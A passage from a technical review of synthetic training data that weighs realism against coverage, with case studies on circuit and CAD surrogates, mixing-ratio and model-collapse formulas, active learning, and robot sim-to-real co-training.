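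ArtNet's advantage over ANG is small considering how much more realistic its circuits are, and three test circuits are too few to establish it firmly. The gain over real data alone is larger and probably doesn't come only from having more data, since a quarter of the combined dataset gave 0.64. An evenly drawn quarter would contain about 512 layouts, compared with 896 in the real training set.

### Clock meshes and the ibex processor

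A chip's clock signal triggers its flip-flops, so it should reach them all at nearly the same time. A clock mesh is a grid of wires that distributes this signal, with amplifiers called buffers at some of the crossings. Detailed simulations of a mesh are accurate but too slow for an optimiser that must test millions of variants.

Khan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *A Surrogate Model for Variation-Aware Clock-Mesh Analysis and Design-Space Exploration*, trained a surrogate on artificial meshes. They measured four statistics in open-source chip designs: the number of flip-flops, their density, how evenly they are spread, and how much of the chip is blocked. They then used Latin hypercube sampling within the observed ranges to generate 50 artificial chips. They simulated 20 buffer arrangements for each chip, each under five random manufacturing variations, for 5,000 examples in total.

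In its new training data, the group put buffers at anywhere from 10% to 100% of the crossings and chose their sizes at random, deliberately without aiming for realism. It had placed buffers in its earlier data with established heuristics, which produced a narrow range of arrangements.

To compare the two approaches, the group varied the share of crossings with buffers on ibex, a real open-source processor. The earlier model was accurate within its training range but much worse outside it, where the same model trained on the new data was considerably better. The realistic rule had excluded arrangements that an optimiser would explore.

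On seven real chips, with 5,000 simulated variations of each, the new surrogate's average error in the signal's arrival time was 3.40 picoseconds, compared with 74.37 for the quick approximation used in mesh design. On ibex the error was 3.53 picoseconds, and the predicted power was within 2.0% on average. Apart from a slightly larger error in power, the errors on real chips were no larger than on artificial ones, although the two tests used different buffer arrangements.

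This is good evidence that matching a few statistics can be enough. But the real chips come from the same family of public benchmarks that supplied the sampling ranges, so the test doesn't show how well the surrogate would work on a chip outside those ranges. The training and test labels also came from the same simulator.

Khan and colleagues also had to account for rare cases of high skew, the difference between the signal's earliest and latest arrival times. Fewer than 1% of random variations had a skew more than three standard deviations above the mean, so five variations per mesh usually included none. The group used the surrogate to find variations with high predicted skew, simulated 500 of them and retrained the surrogate with more weight on the earliest and latest arrivals. The surrogate's average error in the 99.9th percentile of skew fell from 7.95 to 2.09 picoseconds, while its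 error in the mean skew rose slightly.

An optimiser using the surrogate then found a new buffer arrangement for ibex. Detailed simulation confirmed that its 99th-percentile skew was 49% lower and its power 26% lower than with a leading earlier method. It had almost the same number of buffers but 37% less buffer area, so most of them must be smaller. Training data that copied the older heuristics would probably have contained few arrangements like this one.

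### Parts rebuilt from 3D scans

In computer-aided design, engineers usually build a part as a series of steps, such as drawing an outline and extruding it into a solid. A scan of the finished part records only points on its surface. In *CAD-Recode*, Rukhovich, Dupont and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn such points into a short Python program that rebuilds the part.

A fixed procedure generated the million training programs. It combines three to eight circles and rectangles into each outline, extrudes the outlines and joins the resulting solids. It then discards duplicates and programs that fail to produce a valid solid. No human designed these parts, and many look unlike anything a manufacturer would sell.

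The group compared this data with DeepCAD, a collection of parts designed by people. The score is the volume shared by the rebuilt and original parts, as a percentage of the volume they occupy together. Each model made ten attempts per part, and the group kept the one closest to the input points.

| Training programs | DeepCAD parts | Fusion 360 parts | Real scans (CC3D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 designed by people | 80.7 | 67.6 | 56.4 |
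| 160,000 generated | 88.3 | 82.0 | 69.0 |
| 1,000,000 generated | 92.0 | 87.8 | 74.2 |

With equal numbers of programs, training on the generated parts gave better results than training on DeepCAD's parts, even when the test used DeepCAD's parts. This is an exception to the idea that training data should resemble the test data. Rukhovich and colleagues point out that the generated parts tend to have more faces and edges, so the model trains on more varied geometry. The comparison can't separate the effect of geometry from that of the code, which may also matter because they made the generated programs compact to ease learning but had to convert DeepCAD's from another format.

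The procedure also excludes many real parts because it has no operation for spinning an outline around an axis or rounding an edge. The model reconstructs these parts poorly. Increasing the data from 160,000 to a million programs improved the overall score on real scans, but none of the added programs contained the missing operations.

In *cadrille*, Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) added human-designed programs from DeepCAD to the generated training data for a similar model. With one attempt per part, the score on real scans fell from 61.8 to 58.7. They attribute the drop to inconsistent programs, since DeepCAD uses some operations that the generated data lack. Similar shapes can then have quite different programs in the two sets, so the model is trained on conflicting answers. More realistic inputs don't correct this, because the conflict is in the labels.

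The group had more success training on human-designed shapes without their programs. The model generated programs for these shapes and was rewarded for matching them and penalised for programs that failed to produce a valid solid. This reinforcement learning raised the score on real scans to 67.9 and reduced the share of invalid programs from 5.9% to 0.2%. The model's earlier training used only valid programs, so the penalty may explain much of the drop in invalid ones. But Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues introduced the human-designed shapes and the penalty together. Running the same reinforcement learning on generated shapes would show how much the human designs contributed.

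*CADMAGEDDON* (2026) lists later systems that work on less perfect inputs, including noisy scans of objects with several parts and views in which the object is partly hidden. *CADEvolve* (2026) aims to supply operations that public collections of programs lack, such as revolving and rounding. A language model proposes new part generators, and automatic checks remove those that fail. This produced 7,945 generators and about 800,000 programs.

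Better training data may not be the only remedy. *CADENA* (2026) reconstructs parts step by step and uses reinforcement learning. It outperformed earlier methods on every dataset tested. The gains were modest on parts made only by extruding outlines and much larger on real mechanical parts.

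## How should samples be divided between realism and coverage?

A mixture of realistic and uniform samples can work well both on real designs and across the rest of the design space. Even a modest share of realistic samples makes real designs far more common in training, while the rest of the space is sampled almost as densely as before. The best share depends on what the model will be used for and how fast each kind of error falls as samples are added, and engineers rarely know either precisely. Synthetic examples with wrong labels are riskier, because beyond some number they make a model worse. When simulations take a lot of computing time, an engineer can also choose them one at a time instead of fixing the share in advance.

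### Why a mixture works on both tests

Suppose that a share a of the training samples comes from the distribution of real designs and the rest from uniform sampling:

p_train(x) = a × p_real(x) + (1 − a) × p_uniform(x)

Neither term can be negative, so p_train(x) is at least as large as each of them. Dividing by p_train(x) gives

p_real(x) / p_train(x) ≤ 1/a

p_uniform(x) / p_train(x) ≤ 1/(1 − a)

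The density ratio therefore has a limit on both tests, however small the region of real designs is. At a = 0.3, the limits are about 3.3 and 1.4. Of a million samples, 300,000 lie near known designs and 700,000 cover the whole space, which fits the results of the compressor experiment.

Replacing some uniform samples with realistic ones is usually worthwhile. In the five-parameter cluster described earlier, the density ratio is 3,125 when all samples are uniform and falls below 100 when just 1% are realistic. If the mean squared error falls as n^(−2/7), the rate for a Lipschitz function of five parameters, removing 30% of the uniform samples raises the error outside the cluster by only about 11%.

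However, the limit of 1/a applies only to designs from the same distribution as the realistic samples. For a compressor unlike the 14 known ones, the mixture guarantees only the coverage of 700,000 uniform samples, which is slightly less than that of the original million.

### The best share

Let w now stand for the fraction of future inputs that are realistic, instead of the density ratio. Suppose that the error on each kind of input depends only on the number of training samples of that kind, and falls as that number to the power −s. With n samples in total, the average error is

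E(a) = w × C(an)^(−s) + (1 − w) × C((1 − a)n)^(−s)

where C is a constant. At the minimum, moving one sample from either kind to the other brings no benefit, so the derivative is zero:

w × a^(−s−1) = (1 − w) × (1 − a)^(−s−1)

Rearranging gives

a/(1 − a) = (w/(1 − w))^(1/(1 + s))

For w = 0.9 and s = 1, the right-hand side is the square root of 9, so a = 0.75. The total number of samples cancels out.

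| Realistic share of future inputs (w) | Best a, s = 0.25 | Best a, s = 0.5 | Best a, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 85% | 81% | 75% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 91% |

The best split always gives the rarer kind of input a larger share of the training set than its share of future use, because an extra sample reduces the error most where samples are few. Copying the expected mix is wasteful. For w = 0.9 and s = 1, a training set with 90% realistic samples has the same average error as one split evenly, and both errors are 25% above the minimum. The split doesn't need to be precise, since any share of realistic samples from 60% to 85% gives an error within 10% of the minimum.

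In *Representation Matters* (2021), Rolf, Worledge and colleagues derived a more general formula for any number of groups, each with its own constant. They also trained models on five datasets, including photographs, skin lesions and book reviews, varying each group's share. Overall error was fairly flat in the middle of the range but rose sharply when one group was nearly absent, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of a set of animal and vehicle photographs.

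### How the assumptions can fail

The constants probably differ, because a compact cluster of similar designs is usually easier to learn than the whole space. If they do, w/(1 − w) in the formula is multiplied by C_real/C_uniform. For w = 0.9 and s = 1, the best share of realistic samples would fall from 75% to 30% if the error on realistic designs were 49 times smaller for the same number of samples. The share could rise instead if real designs lie close to a limit where performance changes abruptly.

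The exponents can also differ. Rolf and colleagues fitted exponents from about 0.02 to 0.54, and in a set of census records the exponent was 0.018 for women and 0.21 for men. When the exponents differ, the best share changes with the size of the dataset, so a share that works for 10,000 samples may be poor for a million.

Realistic samples may also help with coverage, and uniform samples may help with real designs. If every sample gives the same general benefit, the best split stays the same, because the total number of samples is fixed. But if uniform samples help with real designs more than realistic samples help with coverage, the engineer needs fewer realistic samples.

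*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that more samples brought no improvement for some groups in medical data. Small changes in that data greatly changed the fitted curves.

Finally, the engineer has to forecast w. If an engineer chooses a = 0.75 because they expect 90% of future designs to be realistic, but only half are, the average error is a third higher than with an even split (again for s = 1). If the goal is to minimise the larger of the two errors instead of their average, an even split is best for any w, as long as the constants are equal.

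A small pilot study can estimate the error curves, but not very reliably. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and calculated the share of each genre that should minimise the larger of the two errors. For a new set of 40,000 reviews, the suggested share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten pilot samples. Even so, the suggested shares gave a lower worst-genre error on average than an even split or the genres' natural frequencies.

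Forecasting w is easier when the model has a narrow purpose. An optimiser that improves one existing shape hardly needs accuracy far from that shape, so w is close to 1. In *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026), a surrogate trained on generated shapes near the starting design had an R² of about 0.96, compared with 0.33 when the training shapes were sampled over wide ranges and 0.20 when they were sampled randomly. The random shapes were also physically unrealistic, so distance from the starting design doesn't explain the whole difference.

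### When more synthetic data stop helping

So far we have assumed that the engineer can produce as many samples of each kind as the budget allows. Often, though, the number of real examples is fixed, and the engineer can choose only how many synthetic ones to add. Researchers who train robots on both real and simulated recordings face the same choice.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analyse linear regression in which the synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. When the total number of examples n is much larger than the number of inputs d, the error on real data is approximately

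error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, p is the synthetic share of the training data and c² is the average squared difference between the two labelling rules. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not unless p also shrinks. The group calls this strong model collapse. (Model collapse usually means the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models.)

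The group warns that a synthetic share as low as 1% can cause it. That is true with unlimited data, but at 1% the remaining error is only 0.0001 × c². With 100 inputs, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, this term doesn't match the noise term until there are a million examples.

The formula also shows how synthetic data can help at first and then do harm. If N real examples are available, the total is n = N/(1 − p), so

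error ≈ σ²d(1 − p)/N + p²c²

This is smallest at p = σ²d/(2Nc²), or at p = 1 if that value is above 1. The table uses 1,000 real examples, 100 inputs, σ² = 1 and c² = 0.1.

| Synthetic examples added | Synthetic share | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 0.092 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.100 |

With 10,000 real examples, the best synthetic share falls to 5%, and using it reduces the error by only 2.5%.

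Wrong labels cause the plateau, since the inputs have the same distribution in both sets. If one simulator labels everything correctly, as the compressor study assumes, c is zero and the plateau disappears. A model too simple to fit the whole design space could still plateau, because fitting the many uniformly sampled designs would reduce its accuracy on real ones.

Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem either. Any fixed weight leaves some permanent error, and the best weight tends to zero as the data grow. When Dohmatob and colleagues ran experiments with handwritten digits, the improvement from more data slowed and eventually stopped as the synthetic share increased. With a small language model trained on children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement, but they only predict that it would eventually stop.

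### Theories of the best ratio

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, treat synthetic data as a force that pulls the model towards the generator's answers. A weak pull leaves the model sensitive to noise in a few real examples, while a strong one makes it copy the generator's mistakes. For kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity to the training examples, they find that the best number of synthetic examples M grows as

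M ∝ (1 + σ²/D)^(4r/(16r+1)) × N^((12r+1)/(16r+1))

where D measures how far the generator's rule is from the true one, and r describes the smoothness of the functions that the method favours. When r is large, the exponents are close to 1/4 and 3/4. Ten times as many real examples then call for only about 5.6 times as many synthetic ones. This formula minimises an upper bound on the error, so the true optimum may be different.

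One study trained a model to mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using 100 real scans and between a quarter and eight times as much synthetic data. Moderate amounts of synthetic data reduced the error and larger amounts raised it again, more sharply when the synthetic scans were noisier. However, the generator had been trained on the same research organisation's remaining scans, part of a collection of more than 200,000 scans from two organisations. A hospital with only 100 scans couldn't train such a generator, so it shouldn't expect the same benefit.

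The formula is also hard to apply. In one calculation for images, it gave a best ratio of 1.958 synthetic examples per real one, close to the observed value of 2. After Shidani and colleagues rescaled the data to unit variance, the formula gave 0.12. Rescaling can't change how useful the images are, so the close match is weak support for the formula. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest one to two synthetic examples per real one as a rule of thumb.

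El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, add a checker that discards doubtful synthetic examples. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong, and the checker keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and ρ of the wrongly labelled ones. A classifier trained only on the kept examples does no better than chance when

φ(1 − ε) = ρε

because half of the kept labels are then wrong. If the checker keeps 80% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones, this happens when 73% of the original labels are wrong. Without a checker, it happens at 50%.

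In tests on product reviews, handwritten digits and language models, adding synthetic data steadily improved results when the data was checked accurately. When checking was poor, performance dropped, and any benefit appeared only with very large amounts of synthetic data. Even with accurate labels, a generator trained on too few real examples inaccurately reproduces how the inputs vary together, which also reduces accuracy. An engineer can relabel every generated design with a simulator, but this doesn't correct how the inputs vary together.

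No simple rule seems to cover every model. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds that the best mixing weight both rises and falls as the number of inputs per example grows.

### Measured ratios

Experiments support an intermediate optimum, but its location varies widely between them. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026) added computer-generated pictures of plants to 400 real photographs. For language models, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares several kinds of generated text, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares two sizes of model.

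| Source | Training data | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Darvishpour and colleagues | Canola pictures | 88% |
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | Web text and rephrased web text | About 30% |
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | Web text and textbook-style text, smaller models and datasets | Often under 5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | Real and generated documents, 3 billion parameters | About 12.5% |
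| *Continually self-improving AI* | Real and generated documents, 6 billion parameters | About 25% |

The canola optimum is seven synthetic pictures per photograph, which reduced the average counting error from 1.069 branches to 0.988. Beyond 22 per photograph, the model did worse than with photographs alone. But this limit depends on which synthetic pictures the researchers use. In a further experiment, they used 45 per photograph and varied how often each number of branches appeared:

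| Branch counts in the synthetic pictures | Average error |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.700 |
| As in the photographs | 0.942 |
| 90% of the way from uniform to the photographs | 0.927 |
| As in the photographs, with the frequencies smoothed | 0.912 |

Realistic frequencies were much better than uniform ones, and giving rare counts slightly more than their natural share was a little better still, which agrees with the formula for the best share. The small differences among the last three rows may not be reliable, because each row averages only five runs and the researchers calculated the target frequencies from all 788 photographs, including the test set. In the series that ran from uniform to realistic counts, doubling the number of synthetic pictures raised the lowest error from 0.927 to 1.211, so the quantity still matters when frequencies are realistic.

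A ratio that works in a small trial may not suit the final model. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) attributes this problem in language models to differences in how often training repeats data. Engineers also need some real designs to compare ratios, and Odunlami and colleagues recommend reserving real data for validation and model selection.

### Choosing each simulation by its expected benefit

Active learning avoids a fixed split between realism and coverage. The engineer simulates a small initial set of designs, trains a surrogate on the results, uses it to find the design whose simulation should help most, runs that simulation and retrains. The engineer repeats these steps until the surrogate is accurate enough or the budget runs out.

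The method needs an estimate of the surrogate's uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a common kind of surrogate, gives each prediction a standard deviation s(x), which is small near simulated designs and grows with distance from them. If p(x) describes how often each input will occur in use, the next simulation can be the one with the largest value of

p(x) × s(x)

In the score p × s, p favours realism and s favours coverage. For example, suppose a common design has p = 10 and s = 0.5, and a rare one has p = 1 and s = 3. The common design scores 5 and the rare one scores 3, so the common design is simulated first. If simulating it and retraining reduces its s to 0.1, its score drops to 1, and the rare design, which still scores about 3, is simulated next.

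*Goal-Driven Adaptive Sampling Strategies for Machine Learning Models Predicting Fields* (Parekh and Bekemeyer, 2026) applied this to a NASA research model of an airliner. The shape was fixed, and the simulations varied air turbulence, angle of attack, Mach number and Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the flow). Each simulation used a mesh of about 50 million points. A Gaussian process reached the accuracy targets for lift and drag after 30 initial simulations and about 10 more chosen adaptively. It needed 70 to 80 simulations when all the samples were evenly spread.

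This saves 43% to 50% of the training simulations. Both approaches also used 40 simulations for validation and testing, so the saving in total simulations is 27% to 33%. The choice of surrogate also mattered, because a graph neural network reached the same targets with 50 to 60 evenly spread samples.

Simulations chosen to improve predictions of lift and drag were less useful for predicting pressure. Parekh and Bekemeyer also trained graph networks, each on 60 simulations, to predict the pressure over the whole aircraft. The typical error in the pressure coefficient was 0.035 when the samples were evenly spread, but 0.063 when half of them were chosen using the Gaussian process's uncertainty about lift and drag. Large pressure errors in different places can cancel out in the total drag, so a simulation that adds little to the drag prediction may still be needed to predict the pressure.

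The error fell to 0.023 when the selection also favoured conditions where the two models disagreed about the drag, but the Gaussian process then needed about 30 chosen simulations instead of 10 to meet its own targets. An engineer should therefore decide which predictions matter before starting.

Other reported savings are similar or harder to interpret. In *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation*, Rygiel, Suk and colleagues (2025) needed up to 50% fewer simulations to train models of blood flow. *Data-efficient Bayesian-guided design selection from large candidate sets* (2026) describes a surrogate model for artificial materials trained on 200 of 50,000 candidate designs, or 0.4%. This doesn't establish a 99.6% saving, because 200 randomly chosen designs might have worked almost as well.

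Active learning is most attractive when simulations are slow. Halving the 904 wheel-rim simulations described earlier would save about 650,000 core-hours. But for a compressor simulation that takes under a second, retraining the surrogate after every sample could easily take longer than simulating thousands more designs.

The method can't correct a bad forecast of future use. If p(x) is zero for an unfamiliar kind of compressor, the formula never selects one, however high the surrogate's estimated uncertainty is. Keeping a small uniform component in p(x) prevents this, for the same reason that a mixture limits the density ratio. The surrogate can also underestimate its error where it has no data, so some engineers may prefer to choose a few simulations at random as well.

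## Does realism beat variety for images, robots and text?

Neither realism nor variety is better in every case. For robots, realistic pictures helped a great deal when researchers knew where the robot would work, while variety helped when the place was unknown or the real examples left gaps. The kind of realism also matters, since accurate physics can help more than accurate pictures once a robot has some real recordings to learn from. Training language models on cases that closely resembled a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits.

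### Randomising the scene or copying it

Domain randomisation means training on simulated scenes whose textures, lights, camera positions or physics vary so widely that reality should look like one more variant. Each scene uses simulator settings ξ drawn at random from p(ξ), so the training images x have the distribution

p_train(x) = ∫ p(x | ξ) p(ξ) dξ

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say the aim is for the training distribution to include every image that could occur in reality. The images needn't be as frequent in training as they are in reality, so this is coverage without statistical realism. A weakness it shares with uniform sampling is that each extra setting that varies makes scenes like the real one rarer in the training set.

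The alternative is faithful rendering, which imitates the materials, light and shadows of the real scene. Fewer of its samples show scenes that will never occur in use, but it requires knowing what the real scene looks like.

Randomisation had early successes. Jin and colleagues credit Tobin and colleagues with proposing that random textures, lighting and camera settings let a network trained only in simulation guide a real robot's grasp. *Object Detection using Domain Randomization and Generative Adversarial Refinement of Synthetic Images* (2018) describes a typical procedure. A physics simulator drops objects from a random position. The program then randomly picks the number and colour of the lights, each surface's colour and texture, and a camera position inside a box 20 centimetres wide and 10 high.

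In *BlendTorch* (2020), object detectors trained on unrealistic random scenes beat those trained on photorealistic renderings and even those trained on real photographs. Their scores also varied less over ten repetitions. The software can generate new scenes throughout training, so the number of different scenes may explain the result better than their unrealistic appearance.

Industrial researchers asked the same question. *Synthetic Data Generation for Bridging Sim2Real Gap in a Production Environment* (2023) cites Eversberg and Lambrecht's paper on detecting industrial objects, subtitled "Realism versus Domain Randomization", and another paper on structured randomisation. Jin and colleagues use structured randomisation, splitting the randomness into components that a researcher can switch on separately.

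### What to vary

Jin and colleagues used 100 simulated demonstrations per task, and no real ones, to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns a camera picture and a written instruction into robot movements. They varied different factors in training and tested each version on new variations in simulation and on a real robot, where they changed the tablecloth, lighting, objects, clutter and positions. The study included more than 10,000 real-world trials. The table averages the results over five tasks, such as ringing a bell and stacking bowls.

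| Varied in training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Clutter on the table | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

Varying the table height and camera position helped most. Both change the movement needed to reach an object seen at a given point in the picture, whereas a new background changes only how the picture looks. The ranking also depends on how widely each factor was varied, and more varied textures or a narrower range of heights could reverse it.

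Some of the variety that helped was unrealistic. In the experiment above, each attempt kept one background throughout. Changing the background at every time step raised average success on the real robot from 15% to 21%, although real backgrounds don't change that way. Moving the camera at every step raised it further, to 27%.

Realism also helped. Ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light, improved success on the real robot, but the most compute-intensive rendering setting added little more. Realistic gravity, friction and bounce gave better results than deliberately distorted values, though they helped less than better rendering did.

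Variety can also come from the robot's own attempts. Jin and colleagues continued the training with reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attempts in simulation. Even without randomised scenes, this raised average success on the real robot from 5.6% to 33.4%, nearly the level reached by varying all five factors. Randomising the scenes as well raised it to 42.8%. A robot that learns by trial and error gets into positions that the demonstrations never show, which may explain part of the gain.

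### The same movements with better pictures

*DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested realism alone by keeping the movements and changing only the pictures. A language model reconstructs a scene from a photograph and writes a program that performs the task in a physics simulator. A video model then repaints the simulator's plain pictures to look like the photographed scene. The labels come from the simulator's record of the movements, so they stay correct only if the repainted video follows the simulated motion. In a timing check, about 95% of interactions between the robot and objects in the video were within half a second of the simulation.

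The group trained two kinds of policy, a model that chooses a robot's movements. Diffusion Policy learns each task from scratch, while π0.5 is a large model already trained on other robot data. Each figure below averages three tasks, with 30 trials per task on a real two-armed robot.

| Demonstrations per task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated, plain pictures | 12.2% | 27.8% |
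| 50 simulated, repainted | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| 50 real | 48.9% | 62.2% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated, plain pictures | 47.8% | 63.3% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated, repainted | 72.2% | 82.2% |

The first two rows are a very clean test of visual realism, and the effect is large. Repainted and real demonstrations differ by only about two points, well within the noise of 90 trials. The quality of the repainting also seems to matter. π0.5 reached 44.4% with the video model as released, and 60.0% after Wang and colleagues trained the video model on 1,884 matched pairs of real and simulated videos.

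These results show the value of realism when the target is known, because the repainting starts from a photograph of the scene where the robot will work. *RoboRender* (2026), which describes a similar system, criticises standard randomisation for producing incoherent pictures that still don't match real materials and lighting.

Wang and colleagues also compared a policy trained on repainted data, in which they had the video model vary the objects, backgrounds and lighting, with one trained on ordinary randomised simulation. With a green bottle, the first policy succeeded in 21 of 30 trials on the real robot and the second in 5. The counts were 22 and 10 with a new background colour, and 18 and 2 with altered light. Both training sets were varied, so the result favours realistic variety over unrealistic variety but doesn't show whether realism matters more than variety. The training data also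 covered all three changes, so the test doesn't show how either policy would handle changes it hadn't been trained on.

Some researchers avoid copying any particular place. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a program that generates many varied objects with moving parts, using physically based materials. None of the dimensions, textures or lighting imitates a real test location, and every real scene in the tests was new to the robot. The program makes each object look and move realistically, and uses variety to account for uncertainty about where the robot will be.

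### Joint training on simulated and real recordings

Most engineers have at least a few real examples. Joint training, or co-training, mixes them with simulated ones, usually by drawing each training example from the real set with a fixed probability and from the simulated set otherwise.

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, studied one task, in which a robot arm uses images from two cameras to push a T-shaped block across a table to a target position. A person steered the arm for the real recordings, and a planning program produced the simulated ones. With 10 real recordings, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and adding simulated recordings raised this to 14. With 50 real recordings, adding simulated ones raised successes from 10 to 19 of 20. With 150, the policy succeeded in every trial without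 simulated recordings, so this test could not show any further improvement from adding them.

To find out which differences between simulation and reality matter, the group replaced reality with a second simulator that it could control. It trained policies on 50 recordings from the second simulator and 2,000 from the first, then tested each policy 200 times in the second. It altered the colours, camera angle, centre of mass, target position and objects in the 2,000 recordings, one at a time.

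Performance was most sensitive to errors in the task and the physics, and least sensitive to a general shift in colour. The policy performed 15.5% better with no physics difference than with the smallest one. Wei and colleagues warn that they couldn't put visual and physical errors on a common scale, and that tasks where the robot holds an object firmly may depend less on accurate physics.

They also found that the policy did slightly worse when the two simulators looked identical but had different physics. The same picture then requires a different movement in each simulator, and the policy has no information about which is right. As with the missing surface roughness in the compressor data, the remedy is another input, and adding one that identifies the simulator restored the lost performance. When the group also removed the physics difference, identical pictures helped.

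Policies trained on both real and simulated recordings evidently represent the two differently. A small classifier given a policy's internal signals could separate them with 100% accuracy near the input and 74% to 93% accuracy at the last layer. On the real robot, one policy's movements mostly resembled the real recordings, although it had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. Its movements resembled the simulated recordings in situations that the real ones didn't contain.

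That makes simulation a source of coverage, with diminishing returns once the gaps are full. In the controlled experiments, the squared error in the predicted movements was proportional to

N_sim^(−0.285) × N_real^(−0.587)

where N_sim and N_real are the numbers of recordings. Doubling the simulated recordings therefore cuts the error by 18%, and doubling the real ones cuts it by 33%.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, explain these results by how a policy represents simulated and real pictures internally. If the two sets of representations are far apart, the policy ignores the simulated data, and if they coincide, it confuses simulated movements with real ones. Co-training works best between these extremes, when similar situations have similar representations but the policy can still distinguish simulated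 from real.

The group turned this idea into a training method that uses one part of the representation as a label for simulation or reality and adversarial training to make the rest similar for both. With the best mixing ratio for each of three real tasks, the method raised average success from 15.3 to 21 out of 30. Both figures are optimistic because the ratios were chosen on the same trials. Averaged over all three ratios tested, success rose from 11.6 to 16.3. Aligning the representations without the label did not clearly improve success, which agrees with the earlier warning that alignment alone can discard useful information.

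### How closely must the simulation match?

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared two levels of realism on six tasks, three with a robot arm and three with a humanoid. Each task had 50 or 20 real demonstrations. Some of the simulated data came from "digital cousins", simulations that have the same task, robot and types of object as the real scene but don't copy it exactly. The rest came from a large collection of kitchen simulations that predated the real tasks.

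| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% |
| Real and digital cousins | 81.1% |
| Real and older simulations | 76.8% |
| Real and both | 83.2% |

The older simulations did surprisingly well given that nobody had designed them for these tasks. Their six separate results average 73.5%, so the printed figure may be slightly too high. One easy task, closing a cabinet door, inflates all the gains because success rose from 10% to 100% with any simulated data. Without that task, the gain from digital cousins falls from about 36 points to 25.

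Matching the camera position helped. Success fell from 67% to 56% for the arm and from 95% to 70% for the humanoid when the simulator used its default view instead of an approximate copy of the real one. The match didn't have to be exact, since the simulation left out the fisheye distortion of the humanoid's real camera.

Simulation also helped with object positions missing from the real data. The group removed all real demonstrations with objects in the middle of the workspace, kept the simulated ones, and tested objects placed there. Success rose from 11% to 28% for the arm and from 43% to 100% for the humanoid. With unfamiliar objects, it rose from 33% to 50% for the arm and from 10% to 80% for the humanoid.

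These gains seem to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, who found that adding 100 plain simulated demonstrations to 50 real ones did not help. Quantity probably explains part of the difference, since Maddukuri and colleagues used 1,000 to 10,000 digital-cousin demonstrations per task. When they cut the humanoid's simulated demonstrations from 1,000 to 100, success dropped from 95% to 75%, still above the 65% from real data alone. The mixing ratio matters too. For the same task, success was highest when 99% of the examples came from simulation, and higher proportions lowered it to as little as 60%.

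*Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated two further kinds of realism, in the simulator and in the robot's movements. The robot picks objects off a moving conveyor belt and sorts them by colour. One version of the simulator used careful measurements of the cameras, objects and robot, and the other used nominal values. In each version, the simulated robot followed either adapted human movements or movements chosen by a planning program. Every policy trained on 100 real demonstrations and about 1,500 simulated ones.

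Real data alone gave 52% success, and the most realistic combination gave 86%. On average, the accurate simulator added 18 points and human-like movement added 10. With 50 trials per policy, each of these gains has a standard error of about six points, so the gain from the simulator is probably real, but the gain from human-like movement could be chance. Even the least realistic combination, at 58%, did no worse than real data alone.

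Wei and colleagues found realistic physics more important than realistic images, while Jin and colleagues found the reverse. The tasks differ, since pushing a block depends on friction throughout. But Jin and colleagues also used no real data, so their model had to learn what the real world looks like from the simulation. In joint training, real recordings supply that information. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) relies on this and deliberately leaves textures, lighting and backgrounds unmatched, but matches the camera view, the layout and the response of the robot's controller.

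### Affinity and diversity

Image researchers have a way to measure this trade-off for augmentations such as cropping, rotating or recolouring photographs. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, introduced two quantities for this purpose. Affinity is high when an alteration hardly shifts the data, and diversity is high when the altered data are hard to learn. *Data Augmentation on Graphs* (2022) gives them as ratios:

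affinity = accuracy on altered validation data / accuracy on unaltered validation data

diversity = final training loss on altered data / final training loss on unaltered data

Affinity is calculated using a model trained only on unaltered data. If that model classifies 90% of ordinary photographs and 81% of rotated ones correctly, the affinity of rotation is 81/90, or 0.9. If one model ends training with a loss of 0.1 on ordinary photographs and another ends with 0.3 on rotated ones, the diversity of rotation is 0.3/0.1, or 3.

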